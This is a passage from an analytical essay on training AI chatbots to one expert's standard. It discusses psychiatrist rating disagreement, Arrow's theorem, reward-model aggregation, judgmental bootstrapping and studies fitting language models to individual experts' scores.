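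The paper says that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and its figures nearly support this. It measures disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Disagreement was 0.602 for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Typical disagreement therefore varied little between topics, but seven of the ten answers that divided the psychiatrists most were about suicide or self-harm.

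In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. C stressed that users differ in culture and circumstances the chatbot can't detect, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and psychiatrists could defend either standard.

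### How much a better rubric could have helped

Some of the disagreement probably came from the rubric. A score of 2 on boundaries means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits only half of that description. C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer, and A on the absence of overstepping. Scoring disclaimers and overstepping separately would let them agree on what each answer contained, though they would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

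Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others did, but their rubric gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm. If C followed that rubric, C found the answers the safest and still gave them the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. If C reversed the scale, some of the low agreement on harm was a misunderstanding. The average harm scores are also all close to 4 or above, so few answers can have looked dangerous to anyone who used the scale as written. The ICC, like kappa, tends to be low when the cases hardly differ.

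Constant leniency explains another part, and a developer could remove it by asking experts to choose between answers instead of scoring them. Choices wouldn't help much with boundaries. If C gave 92 percent of answers the same score, C would have no preference in about 85 percent of pairs (0.92 × 0.92).

The messages also left out a lot, and B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people behind the same message. They could then disagree because of missing information rather than different standards. A longer conversation might have supplied some of that information. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we can't tell how much of the variation was occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. The interviews came after the scoring, so the explanations may make the psychiatrists' reasoning seem more orderly than it was.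 And with only one psychiatrist per approach, we can't separate the effect of the approach from personal habit.

Even so, Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have settled the matter, since one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible view. They didn't test this. The closest experiment is in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), which had 60 people in three groups label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for their personal feelings had a kappa of 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 0.15, while the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

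A detailed rubric can therefore produce a lot of agreement, at least among people who aren't experts in the subject, by settling the disputed questions in advance. If the psychiatrists' rubric had required every answer to state that it comes from an AI, A could have applied the rule without believing in it. Agreement would have risen, and C's view would have prevailed because the rubric's author chose it.

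### Recording many views or prescribing one

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data. Descriptive data records what different people believe, as a survey does. For prescriptive data, annotators apply one chosen belief, written down in guidelines, and are supposed to keep their own opinions out of it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive data. Developers who don't decide between them end up with data that serves neither purpose well.

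The kind of data also determines what a disagreement means. In descriptive data, it may reflect a real difference of belief or a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. In prescriptive data, it means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, so the developer has something to fix.

One overseer's edits can't serve as descriptive data about her profession, because they show only what she thinks. They can serve as prescriptive data, but only if she writes her standard down. Without a written standard, a developer who uses five thousand edits from one physician is treating her beliefs as policy without knowing what the policy is. To test whether she has written enough, the developer can give her guidelines to a colleague who disagrees with her and ask him to apply them to new answers. If his verdicts match hers, others can apply the standard without her help. If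 they don't, the guidelines still leave out part of her standard.

### Does averaging produce a standard nobody holds?

The best argument for following one expert in such cases is that a single expert's standard is at least coherent. If the developer averages A's 4 for boundaries with C's 2, the result is a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist thought that described the answer. A chatbot trained on such averages would learn a standard that no psychiatrist has defended.

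Suppose a man tells a chatbot at two in the morning that he feels hopeless but has no plan to harm himself. The chatbot could refer him to a crisis line and stop, keep talking without mentioning help, or keep talking and also give him the number. Three hypothetical psychiatrists agree on how cautious and how engaging each answer is, but they weigh the two priorities differently. Adler gives 90 percent of the weight to caution and 10 percent to engagement, Brook splits it 80 to 20, and Cole 10 to 90.

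| Answer | Caution | Engagement | Adler | Brook | Cole | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Talk and refer | 6 | 7 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Talk | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

The average favours "talk and refer", which none of the three psychiatrists ranks first. The average scores are exactly those of a psychiatrist who put 60 percent of the weight on caution, which none of the three does. That weighting is still coherent, and "talk and refer" is the only answer that all three score above 6. A developer who had hired only Cole would also have a coherent chatbot, but the other two psychiatrists score its answer at 1.8 and 2.6.

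Averaging does more damage when there is no sensible middle, such as when deciding whether to include a disclaimer. Pooling can also make the chatbot inconsistent if each psychiatrist labels a different third of the messages, as developers often arrange to save money. The chatbot may then be cautious on the topics Adler happened to label and chatty on Cole's, for no reason that any of the psychiatrists would accept.

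The larger weakness of coherence as a reason to follow an expert is that it doesn't help the developer choose which psychiatrist to hire, since Adler, Brook and Cole are equally coherent. In this example, a vote would settle the choice. Two of the three prefer "refer" to each of the other answers, and two prefer "talk and refer" to "talk", so the majority's ranking is the same as Brook's. With only two priorities, each pair of answers has at most one weight at which the preference flips, so the psychiatrist with the middle weight is always in the majority. The developer could therefore get the same ranking by following Brook alone, but would have to consult all three to find out that Brook was in the middle.

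### Arrow's theorem

This pattern can fail when there is a third priority. Suppose the chatbot could also begin by explaining that it is an AI and knows little about the man's life, and three psychiatrists rank the answers as follows.

- A: refer, talk, explain
- B: talk, explain, refer
- C: explain, refer, talk

A and C prefer "refer" to "talk", A and B prefer "talk" to "explain", and B and C prefer "explain" to "refer". Each psychiatrist has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three psychiatrists prefer the same alternative.

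In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He set some modest conditions for any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking. The method should work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a group ranking without circles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences should always decide the result. With three or more options, no method meets all of these conditions.

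Following one expert's ranking meets every condition except the last. It never goes in circles, because her own ranking doesn't, and it respects unanimity because she is one of the people who agree. But it ignores everyone else, even when they all prefer the opposite. Arrow observed that dictatorship can be rational in the same sense that any individual can be. The theorem doesn't establish whether her ranking is a good one. It also assumes that her preferences are consistent, which isn't true of an expert who reverses herself on repeated cases.

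The theorem also doesn't make circles inevitable. Adler, Brook and Cole avoid them because their differences lie along one line. The theorem applies only to rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that people can avoid its result if they can submit scores or grades. But a developer who uses scores has to decide whether A's 4 and C's 2 express different opinions of the answer or different uses of the scale. When a question has a true answer, such as whether beta-blockers prevent heart attacks, the task is to find it, and combining independent opinions usually helps.

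Ordinary reward modelling can break the condition about pairs. In the ideal case, a pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by the Borda count, in which an option earns a point from each voter for every rival it beats. Halpern and colleagues point out that such counts are sensitive to near-duplicates, and that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If two experts prefer "refer" to "talk" and one prefers "talk", "refer" wins by two points to one. If we then add two paraphrases of "talk" that all three experts find slightly worse than the original, "refer" gets three points from each of its two supporters and none from the third expert, for a total of 6. "Talk" gets 2 + 2 + 3, or 7, and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. This can't happen with one consistent expert, because one answer can outscore another only if she prefers it. That is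 a technical advantage of relying on one person, but it doesn't make her favourite any better for the user.

### Why product teams let one expert decide

Engineers who test AI products often choose a single decider for more practical reasons. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge of quality. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain advises teams to find a "principal domain expert", such as a psychologist for a mental health assistant, for four reasons. The expert sets the standard for what is acceptable, reveals expectations nobody had written down, keeps judgments consistent, and is more likely to approve of the product in the end because she feels some ownership of it.

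Husain's expert decides whether each answer passes or fails, instead of rating it on eight scales, and writes a critique that explains why in enough detail for a new employee to follow. Husain suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. He thinks people who want eight things measured from 1 to 5 are guessing at what matters, which would apply to the psychiatrists' study. Pass-or-fail judgments might have reduced the confusion over scales there, and critiques would have shown why A and C disagreed. Neither would have resolved the disagreement, since C would presumably have failed many answers that A passed.

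The appeal to consistency repeats the coherence argument, and ownership matters more to the company than to its users. Only the expert's knowledge of the field and of what users want bears on whether she is right. Husain openly accepts that people will have varying opinions and a team can't please them all. That is reasonable for a company that can watch how customers react and change course. Husain and Shankar also acknowledge that a company working across several cultures may need more than one annotator, and a general model always works across several cultures.

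### The case for keeping more than one standard

When people really differ, any rule for combining their choices sets trade-offs between their values. Halpern and colleagues want developers to choose that rule openly. Hiring one expert is also such a rule, because it gives that person's choices all the weight.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that even a majority vote can discard good answers. They had 20 Malaysians judge chatbot answers to 107 questions about local life. Each question had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 85 of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges. A system trained towards one winner would drop the others. For example, one person may reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was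 formed.

The figure of 85 is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers, and the study found 79 percent. So the count by itself doesn't show that distinct cultural outlooks shaped the judgments, though some of the written explanations suggest they did. It does show that a question often has several answers most people find acceptable. This helps the case for a single overseer a little, since her favourite may well be one of them, but it counts against her if she trains the chatbot to avoid the rest.

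The strongest objection to aligning a general model with one expert's corrections comes from Jafari and colleagues, whose results are otherwise the best evidence for the coherence argument. They accept that a crisis hotline could favour experts whose approach suits callers in danger. But a general chatbot's next user may be idly curious about coping strategies or in acute crisis, and they warn that choosing one approach beforehand "risks dangerous mismatches". Strict boundaries may keep some people from relying on a chatbot too much but drive away others who have no one else to talk to.

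### Between one expert and an average

One alternative is for the developer to publish a standard that people can challenge. The developer still picks one answer to each disputed question, perhaps the physician's. Arrow counted both dictatorship and decision by an established code as methods free of conflicting wills, but a code has the advantage that people can argue about its wording. For their challenges to be useful, the developer needs to know which rule each correction is based on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record this, and proposes that they do so for every label. A psychiatrist who objects to C's rule on disclaimers could then find all the corrections that depend on it, and the developer could revise them together. The written rules will have gaps, which someone must fill case by case.

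Another option is to train several models, or one model that can follow several standards. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, so that each rating is labeled with the approach behind it. That keeps the standards separate and coherent, but someone must still decide which standard each user gets. Letting users choose works for tone or length, but a man in crisis cannot choose well between schools of psychiatry, and he might pick the one that requires the least of him. The paper acknowledges that having the model detect what he needs from the conversation is an unsolved problem.

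The developer can also leave the disagreement visible, either by recording how the experts split or by having the chatbot tell the user that they differ. A single label hides the split. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example in which two comments get the same majority label, although the majority is much larger for one of them. But a small panel can only show that a split exists, not how large it is. The Decoder, reporting on the same research, writes that the usual three to five raters per example are often too few. If one psychiatrist in three insists on a disclaimer, there is a 95 percent probability that between 7 and 81 percent of all psychiatrists would do the same. This range assumes that every percentage was equally likely beforehand and that the developer picked the three at random.

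Jafari and colleagues would also use strong disagreement as a signal to bring in a human or make the chatbot more conservative. This seems sensible for suicide and self-harm, but a chatbot that becomes cautious whenever psychiatrists disagree follows something close to A's priorities in the cases they dispute. B would say that this caution will lead some users to close the chat.

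## Why a model of one expert can beat the expert

A developer may have decided whose standard to follow, but nobody applies their own standard perfectly. The physician may let through an answer late on a Friday that she would have corrected on Monday. A model of her judgments doesn't get tired or distracted, so it could apply her standard more reliably than she does.

Psychologists call this idea judgmental bootstrapping. A researcher has an expert judge a set of cases, finds a simple formula that predicts her judgments from the facts she saw, and then uses the formula in her place. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the usual formula as an ordinary regression:

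predicted judgment = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each *x* is a cue, a fact about the case such as the patient's age, and each *b* is the weight the expert seems to give it. The regression sets the weights so that the formula's predictions are as close as possible to her judgments. Although the regression uses no information about what happened to the patients, the formula often predicts their outcomes better than she does.

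### Twenty-nine clinicians and a personality test

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, which consisted of 11 scores per patient, and had rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula for each clinician to predict their ratings from the scores. He then checked both the ratings and the formulas against the diagnoses from the patients' clinics, which had classed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic.

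| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | 0.16 |
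| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

The typical gain from modelling was only 0.03, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they modelled. Most models were still more accurate when Goldberg fitted them to some of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. This was true of 79 percent of the models when they were fitted to 123 patients, and 72 percent when they were fitted to 86.

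The diagnoses were clinical judgments, and Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, notes that for 469 of the patients, the clinics already had the questionnaire results when they made the diagnosis. Three groups of patients were diagnosed without those results. The typical model gained 0.02 in the group of 77 patients and 0.10 in the group of 42, but lost 0.07 in the largest group, which had 181. The evidence that models beat clinicians is therefore weaker than it looks from the overall figures.

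Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings improved accuracy more than twice as much as modelling a typical clinician did. A model can remove only the random variation in one clinician's judgments from one occasion to the next, while averaging also cancels some of the stable errors that differ between clinicians. But a model takes less work to use, since averaging requires all 29 clinicians to rate every new patient.

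The best model of a single clinician was more accurate than the whole pool, but Goldberg could identify that clinician only because he had the diagnoses. A clinician's accuracy was unrelated to how well a formula predicted the clinician's ratings. Clinicians whose ratings resembled the average had models about as good as the average, while the models of less typical clinicians were either much better or much worse. A developer who hires one physician with unusual views, and can't check them against outcomes, likewise can't tell whether the resulting model will be much better or much worse than average.

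### The lens model equation

The lens model, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's comparison of judgment to a lens, explains where the gain comes from. It treats the expert's judgments and the real outcomes as both depending on the same cues. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) used it to combine results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments.

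| Symbol | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes | 0.55 |
| R_e | How well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues | 0.79 |
| R_s | How well the best linear formula predicts the expert's judgments from the cues | 0.80 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of those two formulas | 0.81 |
| C | Correlation between the parts that the two formulas fail to predict | 0.05 |

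The equation that connects them is

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

It holds because regression splits both the outcomes and the judgments into a formula's prediction and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both predictions. If the outcomes and judgments are each scaled to a variance of 1, their predictions have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and their remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). The correlation between judgments and outcomes is then the sum of G·R_e·R_s, from the two predictions, and C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²), from the two remainders.

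Now replace the expert with the formula fitted to her judgments. Her remainder disappears, and so does the term with C. The covariance between the formula's predictions and the outcomes is still G·R_e·R_s, but the predictions have a standard deviation of R_s instead of 1. Dividing by R_s gives the model's correlation with the outcomes:

r_m = G·R_e·R_s / R_s = G·R_e

R_s has dropped out, so the expert's inconsistency no longer reduces accuracy. G is still there, so any wrong weights she gave the cues are still wrong. Subtracting her own accuracy from the model's gives

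gain = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The part after the minus sign is what the formula loses by ignoring anything useful that it can't express. The expert may have noticed a fact that isn't among the cues, or may know that two cues matter only in combination. Both also lower R_s, so a low R_s doesn't prove that an expert is inconsistent; her standard may be too complicated for the formula.

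With Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, the equation gives the expert an accuracy of

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53

and the model an accuracy of 0.81 × 0.79 = 0.64. The actual averages were 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models. The judges' figure differs slightly because multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging products. All these numbers come from the 2007 working paper. The version in *Psychological Bulletin*, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments instead of 259, so its averages may differ a little.

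If the judges had perfect weights but remained as inconsistent as they were, G would be 1 and the result would be 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.65, almost the same as the 0.64 from perfect consistency. Both improvements together would give 0.79. Wrong weights therefore reduce these judges' accuracy about as much as inconsistency does, and bootstrapping doesn't correct the weights.

Goldberg's clinicians had a G of 0.68, an R_e of 0.46, an R_s of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. The typical clinician's model gained 0.07 in accuracy from being consistent, but lost almost 0.05 because it left out what the clinician knew beyond the formula. The average of all 29 clinicians already had an R_s of 0.89, and its C was 0.13, so its model gained 0.04 and lost 0.05, which made the model slightly less accurate than the average itself.

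### How much experts gain

Most of the people in these studies weren't experts. Karelaia and Hogarth classed the participants as novices in 200 of the environments and as experts in only 27. The average gain from modelling was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. C was also much higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03), so the formulas probably missed some of what the experts knew. The gain was also smaller when people had to work out the cues for themselves (0.05), as a physician reading a patient's message does, than when researchers supplied them (0.10).

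Even these gains may be overestimates, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated each model's accuracy as G·R_e. They say the proper test is to try a model on new cases, as Goldberg did.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback during the task, since professionals rarely get it. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices. The models' average gain over the people they modeled was 0.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks on which the models did better, but their task-by-task figures, rounded to two decimal places, show a gain on 35, no difference on 6 and a loss on 11.

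Models did worse than the experts they were based on in some medical and psychological tasks. When clinicians estimated patients' IQs from Rorschach inkblot tests, models of the clinicians did worse than the clinicians themselves by 0.14 and 0.17. When 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, their models' agreement with an expert on the prescribing guideline was 0.05 lower than their own. Across all 14 medical tasks, the models' average gain was zero.

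Whether experts gain less than novices depends on the analysis. The simple average gains were 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. After Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a slightly smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, experts gained more than novices, 0.22 compared with 0.17. The same corrections raised the average in medicine from about zero to 0.35. Because the corrections change the results so much, neither the simple nor the corrected averages are a safe basis for predicting how much one physician would gain.

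The gain also varied with how researchers measured accuracy. It was 0.08 when they compared judgments with an objective outcome, such as a bankruptcy, and 0.03 when they compared them with another person's judgment. Only four tasks used another person's judgment, so the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, a model of the physician would predict what happens to patients better than she does but agree with her colleagues only slightly more than she does, so it would help little with premise 4, that other experts accept the result.

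But a developer may not need the model to beat the physician. A model about as accurate as she is can check thousands of answers a day while she does other work.

### Random weights can beat experts too

The success of these models may owe little to the experts' skill. Armstrong reports that Dawes and Corrigan reanalysed data from four bootstrapping studies in 1974, including Goldberg's, and found that giving every cue the same weight worked better than using weights fitted to the experts. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared experts with random weights on 847 cases from three sets of hiring decisions. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate reliably outperformed the experts. In two of the three sets, the experts' accuracy was within the range produced by weights that changed randomly from one candidate to the next.

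Random weights can do well because a weight's size often matters much less than its sign. Suppose two cues both predict a good outcome and correlate with each other at 0.5. One formula gives the second cue three times the weight of the first, and another formula does the opposite. Their predictions still correlate at 11/13, or about 0.85. If the other formula instead used the first formula's weights with the sign of the second cue's weight reversed, the correlation would be −0.84.

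An average G of 0.81 therefore doesn't require precise weights. In Goldberg's data, a formula that adds three of the questionnaire scores and subtracts two others correlated 0.44 with the diagnosis, better than any clinician or any model of a clinician.

The reply is that someone still has to know which cues to use and which way each one points. That formula leaves out six of the 11 scores and subtracts two of the five it uses, so nobody would arrive at it by giving every score a positive weight. The clinicians' models all used the same 11 scores, but their accuracy ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, so some clinicians clearly had much better weights than others in this task. The reply is right, but experts deserve less credit than it may suggest. Researchers supplied the cues in 211 of the 251 environments for which Karelaia and Hogarth have this information, so the experts' choice of cues rarely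 affected the result.

Experts also sometimes get the direction of a cue's relationship to the outcome wrong. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Patients' suspiciousness had a correlation of 0.49 with the predictions but −0.03 with actual assaults.

Suppose a developer finds that a model of the physician beats her on questions with known answers. That shows she was inconsistent, but not that her weights were good. The developer can check the weights by testing a formula that uses her cues with equal weights. If that formula does just as well, the useful part of her standard is a short list of cues, which she could have written down without correcting thousands of answers.

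### When consistency makes things worse

In the early twentieth century, corn judges rated ears in the spring to predict crop size. A researcher named Hughes had them rate 500 ears and found that they largely agreed with one another. According to Armstrong, a model of a typical judge closely matched the judges' ratings but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear, and making their ratings more consistent would not have corrected that error.

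The physician's advice on beta-blockers has the same problem. Suppose that in 2024 the chatbot told 100 patients with normal hearts that the drug might not help them. She corrected 95 of the answers and let five through because she was in a hurry. A model of her judgments would correct all 100, including the five she missed, which were closer than her corrections to what the trials later found. Armstrong makes a similar point about academic reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings should hope for unreliable reviewers, because an inconsistent reviewer might let one through.

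Armstrong advises modelling at least five experts, and perhaps ten, and choosing ones who differ. This helps with errors that only one of them makes, but it wouldn't have helped with the corn or the beta-blockers, because the other experts held the same belief.

### Predicting for a new population

Armstrong recommends bootstrapping mainly when data on outcomes are missing or poor, because with good data it is better to fit the formula to the outcomes. Developers often lack good outcome data when a product reaches new kinds of users. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested whether human judgment could fill that gap. They asked 1,440 non-experts in the United States to predict the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one in the Southern Hemisphere, where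 the seasons are reversed. Some participants worked alone, while others could first look at a temperature curve for a large American city of their choice.

The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve instead of the estimates. This cut the average error of 16.1°F by 0.75°F for people working alone, and the average error of 12.7°F by 0.63°F for those who saw an American curve. Accuracy improved most for southern cities and not clearly for American ones. Replacing each estimate with the average of the estimates for the months before and after worked about as well.

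A smooth curve corrects an odd guess for April, much as a formula removes a clinician's inconsistency. It can't correct a belief that Sydney is hottest in July, because a curve fitted to that belief also peaks in July. Seeing an American curve reduced the average error by 3.4°F, much more than smoothing did. But it helped least for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, reducing their error by 2.0°F, compared with 4.8°F for American cities.

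Hardy and colleagues also looked at how people adjusted the curve they had chosen. These adjustments made predictions worse for American cities and had little effect for southern ones. But the tenth of participants who knew most about weather made the predictions for southern cities much more accurate. A developer could similarly show the physician the results of the beta-blocker trials and ask how the advice should change for patients unlike those in the trials. Her judgment is probably most useful for these patients, provided she knows how they differ.

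The experiment doesn't show that a model fitted to judgments about one population works for another. Each curve replaced only the estimates it was fitted to, so nobody used a curve fitted to one person's beliefs about Paris to predict temperatures in Lima.

### From a formula to a neural network

Bootstrapping removes inconsistency because the formula is too simple to reproduce it. With 11 weights fitted to hundreds of ratings, the formula cannot record that a clinician misread one patient's scores. A large neural network has enough weights to memorise every judgment in its training data. If it reproduces them all exactly, it is no more accurate than the expert on those cases.

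How the network handles new cases depends on how it was trained and how the developer uses it. Suppose the physician sees 100 similar answers that recommend a dangerous dose, and she corrects 90 and misses 10. A network that treats the 100 answers as alike will learn that she corrects such answers nine times in ten. If it always gives the more likely verdict, it will correct all of them, as a simple formula would. If it picks its verdict at random using the probabilities it has learned, which is how chatbots often choose their words, it will miss one in ten, as she did.

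Worse, a flexible network could turn her random slips into a rule. If most of the 10 answers she missed happened to mention exercise, the network might learn that dangerous doses are acceptable when an answer mentions exercise.

A developer can check for this by having the physician judge some of the training answers again. Suppose she follows her own standard 90 percent of the time and her slips are independent. Her two sets of yes-or-no verdicts will then match on 82 percent of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²). A network that has memorised her first verdicts will match her second ones 82 percent of the time, while one that has learned her standard without the slips will match them 90 percent.

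This test doesn't catch stable quirks, because she would show the same quirk both times. A network can learn more of these quirks than a linear formula can, along with more of her real skill. Ganzach found both in the ratings from Goldberg's clinicians. The clinicians treated one very high score on a scale linked to psychosis as more telling than two moderate ones. This made sense because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis under the diagnostic system of the time. Adding that rule and a similar one for neurosis to the best linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. But Ganzach also describes a third nonlinear rule that appeared in the clinicians' ratings and not in the diagnoses. A network trained on the ratings alone could not distinguish this quirk from the two rules that reflected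 skill.

With a regression, the researcher chooses the cues and can read the weights. Armstrong advises dropping any cue whose weight points in a direction that the expert thinks is wrong. A network that takes whole answers as input can pick up cues that nobody listed, such as length, tone or the mention of a cardiologist. This is useful when an expert relies on signs she can't name, as the neonatal nurses did at first. A large language model may also contain medical knowledge that the physician lacks, which is one reason researchers study whether strong models can outperform the weaker supervisors who train them. But if the physician marks down every answer that doesn't mention a cardiologist, the network will probably learn to do the same, and the developer won't find a weight labelled "cardiologist" to remove.

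## How well a language model learns one expert's standard

Premise 3 requires training to recover the physician's standard without her slips. A simple formula leaves out most of the slips, but a language model with billions of weights, trained on only a few dozen corrections, could learn the slips and still miss the standard.

### Nine experts and one small model

The most direct test is in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, for which a team led by Tzu-Mi Lin adapted Llama 3.1 separately to each of nine experts. The team used the version with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Three of the experts were language-technology researchers and six came from the IT industry. The experts had scored short business proposals, which AI systems had generated from patents, on six qualities such as technical validity and market size.

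The team tried four methods. The simplest gave the model only a description of the quality. Another added some of the expert's scored proposals to the prompt, and a third fine-tuned the model on them. The fourth, model editing, changes selected weights so that a particular input produces a new output, while disturbing the rest of the model as little as possible. Researchers developed editing to update facts, but the team used it to teach the model how an expert scores a proposal. Accuracy is the share of new proposals that the model scored exactly as the expert did.

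| Method | Least accurate for any expert | Average of nine experts | Most accurate for any expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 2.3% | 16.1% | 33.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 10.9% | 27.1% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.5% | 33.3% | 45.9% |
| Model editing | 20.3% | 29.4% | 38.6% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the expert. Fine-tuning raised it from 9 to 46 percent for one expert, while no method got above 23 percent for another. Editing did better than fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but by at most 5 points, whereas fine-tuning led by as much as 26 points where it did better. Lin's team concludes that editing is enough when an expert's scores are close to the model's, and that experts whose scores differ more need fine-tuning.

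All these figures are low, and some are no better than chance. The scores come from a contest that Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*. Its scales have four to six levels, so blind guessing would match 17 to 25 percent of the scores. The unadapted model, at 16.1 percent, did slightly worse than that. A single edit raised the average to 21.7 percent. Further edits helped less and less reliably, with a peak of 25.4 percent after six. (The table's 29.4 percent is higher than this peak, perhaps because the best number of edits differs between experts.)

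The choice of example mattered about as much as the number of examples. Lin's team tried ten examples one at a time, and the average gain ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on which one they used. The same example also helped some experts much more than others, so a developer can't use one good example for every expert.

Much of the early gain may come from learning which scores an expert tends to give. If she gives 45 percent of proposals a 3, a model that always answers 3 will match her 45 percent of the time without reading any of them. The study has no such baseline, so even its best result could partly reflect learning how often she gives each score. Exact matching treats a near miss like a gross error, but the results don't look much better when near misses count. After editing, 58 percent of the model's scores were within one point of the expert's, compared with the 52 percent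 expected for two random scores on a five-level scale.

### Which judgments the model learned

Editing helped with some qualities far more than others. Lin's team argues that this is because technical validity, market size and specificity can mostly be judged from the proposal itself, while competitive advantage, need and innovativeness require outside knowledge or value judgments.

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues studied the same kind of proposals with larger models (*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, 2026). They put up to nine of an expert's past scores in the prompt and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale. The last column below gives their results for GPT-5 mini.

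| Quality | Accuracy before editing | Best accuracy after editing | Alpha for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2% | 44.5% | −0.01 |
| Market size | 20.2% | 41.2% | 0.26 |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 37.6% | 0.08 |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7% | 12.9% | −0.12 |
| Need | 4.1% | 8.9% | 0.40 |
| Innovativeness | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.23 |

The two studies' results are nearly opposite. GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts best on need, where the edited model did badly, and no better than chance on technical validity, where the edited model did best. The explanation from Lin's team also fits the market size result poorly, because market size is hard to judge from a product description of at most 300 characters. An accuracy of 6.6 percent on a six-level scale is well below the 17 percent that guessing would give, so the model must have kept giving scores that the experts rarely gave.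 That is a fault in how it used the scale, and it is weak evidence about whether the model could judge innovation.

The physician's developer should therefore test each kind of correction separately and not assume that those about plain facts in the text will be easier to learn. Using a larger model doesn't guarantee high agreement either, since GPT-5 mini's highest agreement was 0.40. Still, Hirota and colleagues found that models usually agreed with an expert more when given her own past scores than when given other experts' scores, so a few examples do carry some information specific to her.

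### When experts explain their criteria

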